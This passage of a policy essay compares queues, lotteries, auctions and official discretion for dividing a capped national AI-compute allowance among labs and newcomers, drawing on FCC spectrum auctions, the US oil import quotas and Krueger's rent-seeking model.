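| **Total** | **1,020,000** | **800,000** | **800,000** |

A queue puts the whole shortage on whoever comes last, whereas grandfathering spreads it over every existing user. Lab A would lose 220,000 units by being last instead of first, worth $1.32 billion a year at the example's scarcity rent of $6,000 a unit. It could therefore justify spending heavily on lawyers to avoid coming last. Lab C, the government, the universities and D are at greater risk, because any of them would get nothing if it came last.

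Lab A could also inflate its claim. If it applied first and asked for 600,000 units, Lab B would get only 200,000. If the rules allowed transfers, Lab A could then lease the extra 100,000 to Lab B for $600 million a year.

If the government instead held a lottery for 80 lots of 10,000 units, with the six users equally likely to win each lot, each user would win 133,333 units on average. At that average, Lab A would have to switch off nearly three-quarters of its chips, while D would have more than six times what it asked for.

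If anyone may enter and winners may sell, speculators will join. If 994 did, each of the 1,000 entrants could expect to win an average of 800 units, worth $4.8 million a year. The six real users would together win less than 1 percent of the allowance on average and would have to buy the rest. If an application cost $10,000 to prepare, entering would stay profitable until there were 480,000 applicants, who would together spend $4.8 billion on applications, as much as the whole year's scarcity rent.

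A ban on resale would keep most speculators out, but it would also stop lottery winners from selling their permission to those who could use it. Lab A's chips would stand idle while D held permission to run chips it did not own.

A lottery is easier to defend when the lots are small and equal and the applicants are similar. Suppose 200 start-ups qualify for the 20,000 units that the example country could reserve for newcomers. An equal split would give each one 100 units, perhaps too few for a useful project. A lottery for 40 lots of 500 units would give each start-up a one-in-five chance of a usable amount. Officials have little basis for ranking companies with no record, and a poor pick wastes only 500 units. Each lot would still be worth $3 million a year in rent, so the government would need to stop winners from selling their lots.

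None of this applies to the frontier labs, because there are only three, they differ greatly in size, and a large training run needs many chips at once. A queue similarly suits small requests from a reserve that rarely runs out.

### Making the methods harder to abuse

The race to apply is the easiest problem to remove. The government can accept applications for a month and treat them as if they arrived together, then use a draw or a formula if the requests exceed the allowance. The FCC accepted lottery applications in batches, so speed hardly mattered, and its problem was instead the number of applicants.

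*Deposits* make false claims expensive. RCR Wireless reported a filing fee of $200 per licence in one dispute over cellular lotteries, a trivial sum beside the possible prize. A deposit has to be forfeitable, because an applicant that always gets its money back loses only the interest. At $6,000 a unit, a lab that claimed 50,000 units it did not need would risk $300 million. But D would have to find $120 million for its 20,000 units before it had any customers. A lower rate for small requests would help D but would also encourage large applicants to apply through several small companies.

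The Diffusion Rule required *proof of need*. Each licence application for AI chips had to include a purchase order or similar contract, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. But buyers could make orders conditional on approval, so they could order too much at little risk. Installed chips or a signed electricity contract would be more convincing evidence. Established labs can produce such evidence more easily, so requiring it would bring back some of grandfathering's bias towards them.

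*Limits per applicant* can end the race if officials choose the right number. In the example, a limit of 290,000 units would cut Lab A by 210,000 and Lab B by 10,000, and give everyone else their full request. The total would be exactly 800,000, so the order of applications would no longer matter. If D then raised its request to 50,000, the order would matter again. A limit also has to apply to the ultimate owner, as the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption did. Judging by the cellular coalitions, officials also need to watch for private agreements to share the winnings.

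*Loss of unused shares* deals with hoarding. When the holder of a cellular licence awarded by lottery lost it for failing to build a system, the FCC could license the area again. South Korea reclaims idle AI chips from users of its public supply. The Diffusion Rule's paragraph on country allocations counted chips once BIS had licensed them and had no provision for subtracting orders that never shipped. A buyer that won approval early and then changed its mind could have kept others out.

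The government would have to decide what counts as use. Inspectors can easily check whether a holder has installed its chips by a deadline, but installed chips may sit idle. Requiring a minimum level of activity would encourage pointless computation, as a regularly updated baseline does under grandfathering. A six-month deadline for everyone would take shares mainly from newcomers. Lab A could start using a new share within days on chips it already owns, whereas D might need a year or more to find a site, electricity and hardware.

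## Auctions

An auction gives each share of the allowance to the bidder who will pay the most for it. Like queues and lotteries, auctions do not require officials to judge whose work is more valuable, but they give speculators less reason to enter because the winners pay for what they get.

### Selling the example country's allowance

Suppose the example country sells its 800,000 units as eight blocks of 100,000. Each block carries the right to run that much compute for ten years. Every bidder works out what each successive block would be worth to it after paying for chips and electricity. The first block is worth the most, because a lab will use it for its best work:

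| Bidder | Value of each successive block ($ billion) | Blocks won | Total payment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 10, 9, 8, 6, 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Lab B | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Lab C | 8, 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Newcomer D | 6.5 | 1 | 5 |

In a uniform-price auction, companies submit a sealed bid for each block they want. The eight highest bids win, and the price of every block is the highest losing bid. In this example, that is the $5 billion Lab B offered for a third block, so the treasury raises $40 billion. The price comes to $50,000 a unit, about the present value of ten years of the $6,000 annual scarcity rent at 3.5 percent interest.

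Lab A gets 400,000 units, the same number as under plain grandfathering, but pays $20 billion for them. Lab B gets 40,000 fewer than under grandfathering, and Lab C gets 20,000 more. Lab D gets 100,000 units instead of none, but it has to buy five times what it asked for in the queue, so smaller blocks would suit newcomers better.

The government and the universities get nothing, because they did not bid. The legislature could give them money to bid with, or hold back a reserve for them. A reserve of one block would cover the 100,000 units they used before the treaty. With seven blocks left to sell, Lab A would lose its fourth block, the price would rise to $6 billion per block, and the treasury would raise $42 billion, slightly more than before. With a different set of bids, a reserve could reduce revenue.

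Labs A, B and C would object to paying $35 billion for permission to run chips they already own. The American acid rain programme, which capped sulphur dioxide from power stations in the 1990s, avoided most of this kind of dispute. The government gave nearly all the permits to existing power stations, but each year it held back about 2.8 percent of them, auctioned those, and returned the money to the companies that would otherwise have received them. The same fraction of the example country's allowance would be 22,400 units, enough to meet D's original request.

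### Problems with bidding

Lab A can gain by bidding for less than it wants. If it bids for only three blocks, Lab B wins the eighth and the highest losing bid falls to Lab C's $4 billion. Lab A's profit, the value of its blocks minus what it pays, rises from $13 billion to $15 billion. The treasury loses $8 billion, and a block worth $6 billion to A goes to B, which values it at $5 billion. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) shows that large bidders generally have this incentive when all winners pay the same price. This would be a serious problem for compute, because a few labs would buy most of it.

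A Vickrey auction removes the incentive by charging each winner what its blocks would have been worth to the other bidders. In the example, Lab A would pay $12 billion for four blocks, or $3 billion each, while C and D would pay $5 billion each. A government would struggle to defend a sale in which the largest lab pays the lowest price per block.

Some bidders need several blocks together and cannot use fewer. A lab that needs 300,000 units for a training run and wins only 100,000 may have spent $5 billion on a share it cannot use. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) argues for combinatorial auctions, which let a company bid for a package, such as an uninterrupted stretch of time in a data centre. A company that does not win the whole package pays nothing. These auctions are harder to run and explain, and small bidders may struggle to compete with a large bid for everything.

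### From hearings to auctions

Before the lotteries, officials judged rival applicants for radio licences in comparative hearings. Their criteria were vague, and some had little evidence behind them. For 28 years the FCC favoured applicants whose owners promised to run the station themselves. The D.C. Circuit struck down that policy in *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993) because the agency could not show that the policy led to better stations.

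Hearings also gave applicants a reason to court the officials who would decide. In 1958 Richard Mack, an FCC commissioner, resigned after a congressional inquiry found that he had taken money from a lawyer helping one of the applicants for a Miami television channel. The next year the economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* that the government should sell the right to use frequencies. Congress authorized such sales in 1993.

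The budget act that Congress passed in August 1993 let the FCC auction spectrum licences when applicants competed for them. Congress told the agency to recover part of the spectrum's value for the public, but also to avoid excessive concentration of licences and to spread them among small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or minorities.

The FCC chose the simultaneous multiple-round auction, which had been proposed by economists working for telephone companies, among them Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee. All the licences are offered at the same time. In each round, bidders can raise the bid on any licence, and the FCC then publishes the results. If the Chicago licence becomes too expensive, a company can switch to the Detroit licence, which it could not do if the FCC had already sold it.

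An activity rule stops bidders from waiting to see what everyone else will do. Each company pays a deposit that determines how much it may bid for, and it loses some of that eligibility if it bids for too little in a round. Under the stopping rule, bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes without a new bid on any of them.

The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million in five days. A 2021 auction of frequencies for 5G phones raised $81 billion. In the 1990s, according to the FCC, auctions took an average of 233 days from application to licence, little more than half as long as lotteries.

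It is harder to measure whether the licences went to the companies that could use them best. *The FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton 1997) found encouraging signs in the early sales, where similar licences sold for similar prices and companies assembled groups of neighbouring licences. But *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction* (Fox and Bajari 2013) estimated that a 1996 sale, which split the country into 493 small areas, would have produced an outcome worth nearly half as much again if it had sold four large regional licences instead. Compute is easier to auction because one H100-equivalent is much like another and bidders don't need to assemble neighbouring areas.

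Bidders also found ways to collude. Cramton and Schwartz (2000) describe one in *Collusive Bidding*. US West wanted a smaller company, McLeod, to stop competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which the FCC had numbered 378. It outbid McLeod on Iowa licences with bids ending in 378, and McLeod gave up Rochester. The FCC later made bidders choose from a list of amounts, which removed that signal. Three frontier labs that bid against each other in every compute auction would have many other chances to collude, so sealed bids would be safer than open rounds.

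High revenue is a poor measure of an auction's success. In *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies*, Hazlett and Muñoz (2009) compared mobile phone markets and found that consumers gained far more from having additional spectrum in use than governments gained from selling it. A government that withheld compute to raise the price could similarly lose more than it earned.

### Bidding credits and the NextWave bankruptcy

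A bidding credit is a discount on the winning price for small or new companies. Suppose D values its block at $4.5 billion instead of $6.5 billion. Without a credit, it loses to Lab B, and the price is $4.5 billion. With a 25 percent credit, D can bid $6 billion, because it would pay three-quarters of the price. It now beats B's bid for a third block, the price rises to $5 billion, and D pays $3.75 billion. The treasury raises $38.75 billion instead of $36 billion, because the larger labs pay more.

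Ayres and Cramton (1996), in *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity*, studied a 1994 auction of regional paging licences that gave firms owned by women or minorities large bidding credits and easy payment terms. They estimated that these preferences raised revenue by 12 percent by increasing competition.

The FCC combined a set-aside with credits and loans in its C-block auction, which ended in May 1996. Only companies with revenue and assets below set limits could enter. Small businesses received a 25 percent credit, paid 10 percent of the price up front and had ten years to pay the rest, with only interest due for the first six.

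These terms encouraged reckless bids, because a company could keep its licences if they rose in value and default if they fell. Suppose D thinks a block is equally likely to be worth $9 billion or $4 billion. If it has to pay in full, it should bid no more than the average, $6.5 billion. If it can put down 10 percent and default without further penalty, it can bid up to about $8.2 billion before it expects to lose money.

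C-block bidders offered about $10 billion, more than twice as much per person covered as the large phone companies had paid for similar licences a year earlier. NextWave, a start-up, won 63 licences for $4.7 billion. Investors then lost enthusiasm for wireless companies. NextWave could not raise the money it owed and filed for bankruptcy in June 1998.

The FCC declared the licences cancelled and sold them again in January 2001 for nearly $16 billion. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law had barred the agency from revoking them solely because NextWave had not paid. NextWave eventually sold most of the licences to Cingular and Verizon for billions of dollars. By then, much of the spectrum had gone unused for years.

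Radio licences are not property under American law, but the FCC still could not take them back from a bankrupt bidder. A legislature that wants to recover compute from a bankrupt lab would need to write an exception into its bankruptcy law. It should also avoid lending bidders the purchase price, since a regulator that is also a creditor has conflicting reasons to act. The FCC stopped offering instalments after its C-block auction failed.

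### American auctions since 2023

Congress let the FCC's auction authority expire in March 2023 and did not restore the general power until July 2025. In the meantime it permitted one sale, of 200 licences that the FCC had taken back after an earlier auction. Neenan (2026), in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*, reports that the sale was the FCC's first auction in four years and that the agency must now sell at least 800 megahertz of spectrum by 2034. A similar lapse would do more harm to a system of one-year compute shares, because every share could expire before anyone had the power to sell new ones. The law could prevent this by extending existing shares until the next sale.

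The 200 licences show what can go wrong with bidding credits even without loans. They were left over from an auction that opened in 2014 because bidders had defaulted or withdrawn their bids, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC’s AWS-3 spectrum auction*. In that auction, two companies financed largely by the satellite broadcaster Dish claimed small-business credits worth $3.3 billion. The FCC decided that Dish effectively controlled both companies and refused the credits, and the companies defaulted on some of the licences they had won.

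Under FCC rules, a bidder that defaults must cover the shortfall if the licences later sell for less. Inside Towers' *AWS-3 Auction Concludes with All 200 Licenses Sold* reports that bids in 2026 passed the $2.9 billion needed to clear the debt from Dish's default, so Dish's owner, EchoStar, owed nothing more. The rule covers only the price shortfall, so the public was not compensated for the roughly eleven years the frequencies sat unused.

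The resale went smoothly. The FCC's *Auction 113* (2026) records 72 rounds, 17 qualified bidders and seven winners, who together bid $3.57 billion. Under the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026), winners had to deposit 20 percent by 13 July and pay the rest by 27 July, and could receive licences only after paying in full. A bidder who defaulted owed any shortfall plus a 20 percent penalty.

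The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Grants Auction 113 Licenses* (2026) reports that the agency granted 199 of the licences on 26 August, 196 days after applications closed. A one-year compute share would need a much quicker process, which the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative shows is possible. This carbon market, run by a group of north-eastern states, has held sealed-bid auctions every three months since 2008.

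Small companies won almost nothing in the FCC's 2026 spectrum auction. According to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*, Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T won 194 of the 200 licences and bid 99.7 percent of the money. Verizon alone bid $3.16 billion. Bidding credits came to $541,250, about 0.015 percent of the total.

The FCC nevertheless considers its credits a success. Its *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026), which sets rules for the next large auction, notes that 46 to 79 percent of winning bidders in recent sales were small businesses or rural providers. The agency argues that the credits are meant to give these bidders an opportunity, and that the number and price of the licences they win do not disprove that they had one. But a count of winners gives a company with one rural licence the same weight as Verizon. For compute, a better measure would be the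 fraction of the allowance that newcomers hold and use.

The FCC's next spectrum auction will offer bidding credits of 15 percent to companies with average revenue of up to $55 million and 25 percent to those with up to $20 million. Rural providers also get 15 percent. The FCC declined to add a 35 percent credit for the smallest firms, partly because larger discounts might encourage bidders to game the rules. It also rejected a proposal from rural carriers to reserve 40 percent of the spectrum in certain counties.

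Some public-interest groups and small internet providers wanted a *holding cap*, a limit on how much any one company could buy. The FCC refused to set one before bidding and will instead review the winners case by case after the sale, when it can see the results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026) notes that the same review will apply to later purchases from other companies.

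This approach avoids excluding a useful buyer by mistake, but it leaves bidders less certain about what they can keep. It would also let officials veto a lab after it had won. A fixed cap is more predictable. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, for example, limits each bidder to 25 percent of the permits in a single auction.

A holding cap can benefit the company it restricts. If the example country limits every lab to three blocks, the result is the same as when Lab A deliberately bids for only three. The price falls to $4 billion, and A makes $2 billion more profit than it would without the cap. The treasury bears most of the cost. The case for a cap is therefore that it stops one lab from dominating or from buying compute to keep it away from rivals.

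Bidding for the next spectrum licences will start on 27 April 2027, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*. The FCC (2026) has proposed a clock auction, which would suit compute well. In this format, the agency names a price for a generic block, each company says how many it wants, and the price rises until demand no longer exceeds supply. In the example country, bidders would want nine blocks at $4.5 billion each. At $5 billion, Lab B would give up its third block, and the auction would end with the same winners and price as the sealed-bid sale.

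### Plan A's permit sale

Plan A would sell permits for robots as well as compute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Countries would cap their production of robots and compute and confine AI-run industry to special economic zones. Companies would have to buy a permit before building. Permits would go to the highest bidders, who could then trade them freely. The government would pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

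Because the permits cover building, owners of existing chips would presumably keep them without paying. This grandfathering would matter less each year. If the stock of compute grew fourfold annually, chips from before the sale would make up a quarter of total compute after one year and a sixteenth after two.

In the scenario, a robot permit costs about $200,000 in 2032 and the American cap is 80 million robots, so permits for all of them would be worth $16 trillion, or roughly $47,000 per American. Astral Codex Ten gives the dividend as $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation. The scenario ties the payment to compute because most other goods become so cheap. This 64-fold rise in two years is much faster than the permitted growth in compute, so most of it would have to come from higher permit prices, other revenue or the adjustment for falling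 prices.

In a podcast summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox note that only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario. Most families would then depend on the dividend, so any change to the cap would affect their income. If demand for compute were strong, selling more permits would raise the dividend, and voters might press the government to loosen the treaty. If extra permits lowered the price sharply, voters might instead press it to sell fewer. In the example country, the treasury earns most by selling seven blocks, one fewer than the treaty allows.

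Growiec and colleagues find that Plan A's permits amount to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. This would reduce income inequality, but a small group would still own the machines. The researchers contrast this with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the machines. Permits have an advantage over an ordinary tax because a company has to pay before it builds, so it has fewer chances to hide the income later. The comparison assumes that governments can monitor the zones closely.

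*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how governments would monitor compute but has no procedure for deciding what they should permit. The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to include and that handling disputes case by case would still be better than the present situation. It also invited better proposals. This reply is more persuasive for relations between countries than for a domestic permit sale, where bidders need to know the size of each sale, any limits on buyers and what happens if the cap changes.

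Tradable permits for compute would also be unusual. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, observes that governments use them widely for pollution and natural resources but rarely elsewhere, with exceptions such as taxi licences and airport landing slots. It helps that regulators can count compute, like pollution, in standard units. But the danger from compute depends on what the buyer trains with it, whereas a ton of sulphur dioxide does the same kind of damage whichever power station holds the permit.

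Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests spending auction revenue on AI infrastructure and auditors in emerging economies. This might persuade more countries to accept a treaty, but voters at home would benefit less from the money.

### Short leases and long rights

Spectrum licences are an imperfect guide to how long a compute share should last. Licences in the next FCC auction will run for 15 years, partly because the winners must wait for satellite users to leave the band before they can build. The frequencies will be as usable at the end of that period as at the start, but AI chips age quickly. In 2025 Amazon shortened the working life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI.

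A right to run a certain number of H100-equivalents outlasts the chips, because the holder can replace them. It may also become far more powerful as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, one unit would do after five years what 243 units did at the start. A treaty council might respond by cutting the total, and a government that had sold ten-year rights would then have to take some of them back.

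Suppose the example country's allowance falls by a quarter after three years. If the government had sold fixed numbers of units, it would have to buy back 200,000 of them with seven years left. That would cost about $7.3 billion at the old rent, but the rent would probably rise because the cut would make compute scarcer. The government could avoid this bill by selling percentages of the allowance instead, so that Lab A's 400,000 units would automatically become 300,000. Bidders would pay less for percentages because they would carry the risk of a cut.

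Auctioning percentages of the allowance works badly if the allowance grows. After two years of fourfold growth, Lab A's half of the total would be 6.4 million units, and the government would have nothing new to sell to D.

Short leases avoid both problems and make entry cheaper. At a rent of $6,000 a unit, a block costs $600 million for one year, about $2.2 billion for four years and $5 billion for ten. D could raise the money for a one-year lease more easily. But a lender would hesitate to finance a data centre that might lose its permission to operate after a year, and a rival could outbid D just as D's building was ready. Lab A has other sites and more cash, so it could survive a year in which it was outbid.

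A reasonable compromise is to stagger leases of about four years, close to the working life of the chips. The example country could sell leases on 200,000 units each year as leases on another 200,000 expired. Newcomers would have a chance to enter each year, and no lab would have to renew everything at once. If the treaty cut the allowance by 10 percent, the government would sell 120,000 units that year instead of 200,000. It could absorb a cut of up to a quarter in one year this way without ending any lease early.

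Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017) suggest another middle course in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses to Encourage Innovation and Investment*. A licence holder would name a price, pay a yearly fee proportional to it, and have to sell to anyone who offered that amount. A high price would protect the licence but raise the fee, so holders would have a reason to price honestly, and idle licences would be sold. With compute, a rival could force a sale during a training run, so the rules would need to delay the transfer until the run had finished and limit how long a run could last.

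## Licences granted by officials and the US oil import quotas

An auction can leave out work that mainly benefits people who will never bid. Under discretionary licensing, officials instead judge each application on its merits and decide who gets a share. Chinese officials already direct some of the country's computing power this way.

### How officials would choose

The legislature lists the criteria, such as scientific value, national security and jobs. Applicants then explain how much compute they want and how they would use it. An agency compares the applications, grants some in full and others in part, and may attach conditions. A rejected applicant can appeal to a board or a court.

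Suppose the universities in the example country want 10,000 units for a model that forecasts epidemics, and Lab B wants the same units for a shopping assistant. At the auction price of $50,000 a unit, Lab B would pay $500 million for ten years. The universities might raise $20 million, even if their forecasts could save the country billions. An official could consider that benefit and give the units to the universities. Officials can also respond to events that no formula anticipated, such as the theft of a lab's most advanced model.

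Officials know less about each project than the applicant does. The universities have a reason to exaggerate what their forecasts can do, and Lab B could describe its shopping assistant as a boost to national productivity. The criteria also conflict. A statute can list jobs and scientific value, but it can't set how many jobs outweigh a discovery, so the result depends on who decides. The FCC's hearings for radio licences had the same weakness. The legislature could instead give the universities money to bid with, but it would still have to judge how much their work was worth.

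### Why a right to import oil had value

The United States limited oil imports from 1959 to 1973 under the Mandatory Oil Import Program. President Eisenhower imposed the limits because cheap foreign oil was discouraging exploration at home, which he considered a threat to national security. According to the US Tariff Commission's *World Oil Developments and U.S. Oil Import Policies* (1973), the limit east of the Rocky Mountains was at first 9 percent of demand. In 1962 President Kennedy changed it to 12.2 percent of domestic production. The western states produced less oil than they used, so companies there could import the difference.

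An earlier voluntary programme had collapsed within two years. Many companies ignored it, and others imported products it did not cover. *The Mandatory Oil Import Quota Program* (Cicchetti and Gillen, 1973) reports that imports of partly refined oil rose by 6,700 percent between 1957 and 1958.

The mandatory programme started with a formula, and officials gained discretion as they added exceptions. A compute allowance could easily develop the same way.

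Around 1970, domestic oil cost about $1.50 a barrel more than foreign oil, so permission to import one barrel, or a "ticket", was worth about $1.50 to a refiner. The government gave away this scarcity rent by issuing the tickets free, mainly to American refiners, which were easy to identify and used nearly all the crude oil. It could instead have sold the tickets or let foreign exporters collect the difference.

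### How refiners got tickets and traded them

Each refiner's tickets depended on how much oil it processed. Under the sliding scale for 1969, a refiner east of the Rockies received tickets for 19.5 percent of its first 10,000 barrels a day, 11 percent of the next 20,000, 7 percent of the next 70,000 and 3 percent of anything above that. A refiner that processed 100,000 barrels a day therefore received:

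(10,000 × 0.195) + (20,000 × 0.11) + (70,000 × 0.07) = 9,050 tickets a day

At $1.50 each, those tickets were worth $13,575 a day, or nearly $5 million a year. The same calculation for other sizes shows how strongly the scale favoured small refiners:

| Barrels processed a day | Tickets a day | Value of tickets a year | Value per barrel processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,950 | $1.1 million | 29 cents |
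| 30,000 | 4,150 | $2.3 million | 21 cents |
| 100,000 | 9,050 | $5.0 million | 14 cents |
| 300,000 | 15,050 | $8.2 million | 8 cents |

These figures leave out a guaranteed minimum for companies that had imported oil before 1959, which the government phased out by the end of 1970.

Many refiners received tickets even though they were so far inland that moving foreign oil from the coast cost too much. An inland refiner could assign its ticket to a coastal refiner, which imported the foreign oil and supplied the inland refiner with domestic oil at a discount. If the coastal refiner kept 20 cents of the $1.50, the inland refiner got its oil for $1.30 less than the market price.

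The rules allowed these exchanges but banned selling tickets for cash. One explanation that the US Tariff Commission cites is that officials did not want to admit publicly how much the tickets were worth. A ban on selling compute shares would encourage the same kind of barter. Newcomer D could let Lab A use its share in return for cheap cloud services, and the public would never see a price.

A sliding scale would also be a simple way to help smaller labs. Suppose the example country's three labs keep 90 percent of their first 100,000 units, 75 percent of the next 200,000 and 45 percent of the rest. Lab A gets 330,000 units, Lab B 240,000 and Lab C 90,000, which uses exactly the 660,000 units left after the set-asides. Lab A gets about 36,700 fewer units than it would under equal percentage cuts, a difference worth $1.8 billion at the auction price. But if A could split into five companies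 with 100,000 units each, it could claim 450,000 units, so the government would need a test for common ownership, like the one EPA used for newcomers to the HFC programme.

### Exceptions to the quotas

Seven weeks after the programme began, Eisenhower exempted oil that arrived overland. This made some sense, because an enemy could not easily cut off supplies from Canada or Mexico. But Mexico had no pipeline to the American cities that wanted its oil. Companies therefore shipped Mexican oil by tanker to Brownsville, Texas, then trucked it into Mexico and straight back so that it qualified as an overland import. Another tanker then took it to the East Coast. Officials meanwhile refused the exemption to Canadian oil bound for Ketchikan, Alaska, because the rail cars had to make a short ferry crossing, according to a passage from the Cabinet Task Force report in Knowledge Problem's *Politicized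 Implementation of U.S. Oil Import Quotas, 1959-1973*. The Brownsville trips ended after Mexico received a fixed quota in 1971.

Canadian oil caused a larger problem because, from 1963, it counted toward the total import limit east of the Rockies but had no limit of its own. Each additional Canadian barrel therefore reduced the amount that could be imported from elsewhere. By 1969 Canada supplied 39 percent of US oil imports. In 1970 President Nixon imposed a quota on Canadian oil.

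Chemical companies argued that expensive American oil made it hard for them to compete abroad, and in 1965 they won tickets of their own. Most could not use crude oil, so they exchanged the tickets for the materials they needed. To qualify, a plant had to turn more than half of its inputs, by weight, into petrochemicals. Qualifying plants received tickets based on all their inputs, so a plant that fell from 51 to 49 percent would lose all of these tickets.

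Other companies negotiated individual deals. Phillips Petroleum agreed to invest about $220 million in Puerto Rico and in return could import 50,000 barrels a day there and ship gasoline to the mainland. In the Virgin Islands, Interior Secretary Stewart Udall chose Hess Oil over Coastal States Gas and announced that he would allow no more refineries, to protect the reefs. He published no explanation of why he chose Hess. These deals brought investment to the islands, and some of the money went into a conservation fund. But any later entrant needed a similar deal to compete.

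The Oil Import Appeals Board heard hardship cases. At first it corrected errors and made small grants within the overall import limit. A 1963 proclamation dropped the reference to that limit, and another in March 1973 removed the remaining cap on the board's grants. The US Tariff Commission quotes the law professor Kenneth Dam's complaint that the board's opinions were too general to show what principles it followed. By 1973, presidents had issued 24 proclamations to set up and amend the programme.

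Bohi and Russell, in *Continuity and change in oil import policy*, conclude that almost every organised group got something from the quotas. The main losers were ordinary consumers and, surprisingly, the large international oil companies that had imported the most before the quotas. These companies lost nearly every dispute because each new exception took part of a limited market from them. The largest user of a scarce resource may therefore do badly when officials can grant exceptions, particularly if its smaller competitors have supporters in Congress.

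### The 1970 Cabinet Task Force

In 1969 Nixon asked a group of cabinet members, led by Labor Secretary George Shultz, to review the programme. A majority recommended replacing the quotas with a tariff of about $1.45 a barrel on most foreign oil. Bergsten told Henry Kissinger in January 1970 that the change would benefit consumers by perhaps $5 billion a year (*Memorandum From C. Fred Bergsten of the National Security Council Staff*). The tariff would also raise money for the Treasury and remove much of the bureaucracy that companies lobbied.

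The $5 billion figure seems too high for the plan's first step, which would have lowered the domestic price by only about 30 cents, from $3.30 to $3.00 a barrel. At 1970 consumption, that would have saved about $1.6 billion. Saving $5 billion would have required the price to fall by more than 90 cents, slightly more than even Shultz wanted.

Cicchetti and Gillen estimated that high prices transferred $7.4 billion from consumers to oil companies in 1970. The economy lost another $3.5 billion, partly by producing expensive domestic oil when cheaper foreign oil was available. Half of that loss depends on the assumption that demand responds to price as strongly as supply does. They also warned that state limits on oil production and a law requiring American tankers for domestic shipping caused some of the price difference.

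Ticket holders received only a small part of this money. The quota east of the Rockies covered about 1.2 million barrels a day, so its tickets were worth at most about $670 million a year. Domestic oil producers gained much more, because they could sell all their oil at the higher price. Under a compute cap, all the scarcity rent would go to the holders of shares, so the method of dividing the shares would matter more than the method of dividing the oil tickets did.

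The secretaries of the interior and commerce and the chairman of the Federal Power Commission dissented. The State Department's *Minority Report* records their argument that a tariff designed to produce a $3 price was a form of price fixing. They feared that further cuts, to $2.50, would leave the country dependent on distant suppliers within ten years. They blamed the programme's faults on poor administration, not on quotas. But even if they were right that imports had to be limited, the government could have kept the same limit and auctioned the tickets instead of giving them away. An auction is also better than a tax for compute, because a treaty would cap total use and a tax might not keep use below the cap.

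Nixon made no major changes and explained only that "reasonable men can and will differ" about the findings. His advisers had warned him that the public would see such a decision as a surrender to special interests, according to the State Department's *Notes on a Meeting of the Cabinet Task Force* (1969).

Rising demand soon forced President Nixon to loosen the quotas. In January 1973 he raised the limit east of the Rockies from 1.165 million to 2.025 million barrels a day, and in April he replaced the quotas with a fee that any importer could pay. By then foreign oil cost about as much as domestic oil, so the tickets had lost most of their value. Existing holders could still import some oil without paying the fee, but this exemption would shrink each year and end in 1980. The island deals survived as "long-term allocations". A government could similarly phase out free compute shares as it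 moved to auctions.

Nixon relieved a shortage by raising the US limit on oil imports. A government bound by a treaty could not raise its own compute limit, so every exception it granted would reduce someone else's share.

### Krueger's model of rent-seeking

In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), the economist Anne Krueger explained why licences can cost a country more than the higher prices they cause. She imagined a country where people either farm or distribute imported goods. When the government limits imports, distributors with licences earn more than farmers. Some farmers then leave their fields to compete for licences, and more follow until the average income from distributing and competing falls to the farm wage.

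Suppose a farmer earns $10 a day, 100 people can distribute all the permitted imports, and customers pay $3,000 a day for distribution. The 100 distributors could have earned $1,000 by farming, so the rent is $2,000. If anyone may compete, people will join until 300 of them share the $3,000, because each then expects to earn $10. The 200 extra people don't increase the supply of imports, and they no longer grow $2,000 worth of food, so the competition wastes the entire rent.

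How companies compete for licences depends on how officials allocate them. If officials give out licences in proportion to factory capacity, companies build factories they don't need. If they divide licences among all applicants, too many small importers stay in business. If they decide case by case, companies travel to the capital, hire officials' relatives or offer jobs to the officials themselves.

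Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds in India were worth 14.6 billion rupees in 1964, or 7.3 percent of national income. Import licences accounted for most of this, about 5.1 percent of national income. She had no direct data on the value of the licences, so she assumed they were worth 75 percent of the value of imports. An Indian government committee had put their value at 100 to 500 percent.

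Her evidence for Turkey was better. In 1968 a sample of goods covering about a tenth of imports cost 1,443 million lira, including duties and landing charges, and sold for 3,568 million at wholesale. She allowed wholesalers a 50 percent markup for their normal costs and profit, which left 1,404 million lira as the value of the licences. Scaled up to all imports, the licences were worth about 15 percent of gross national product (GNP).

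### How much of the rent is wasted

These percentages measure the value of the rents rather than what people spent to get them. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) points out that they are therefore only an upper bound on rent-seeking costs. The same caution applies to *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984), which put the cost at 30 to 45 percent of India's GNP in 1980–81. That estimate covers controls on capital, goods and labour as well as trade, and assumes that competition for the rents wasted resources equal to their full value.

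Competition wastes the whole rent only if anyone can enter and people keep joining until they expect no gain. Fewer contestants waste less. The economist Gordon Tullock, who recalls his part in developing the idea of rent-seeking in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), analysed a contest in which each competitor's chance of winning equals its fraction of the total spending. If *n* equal competitors want a prize worth *V*, together they spend:

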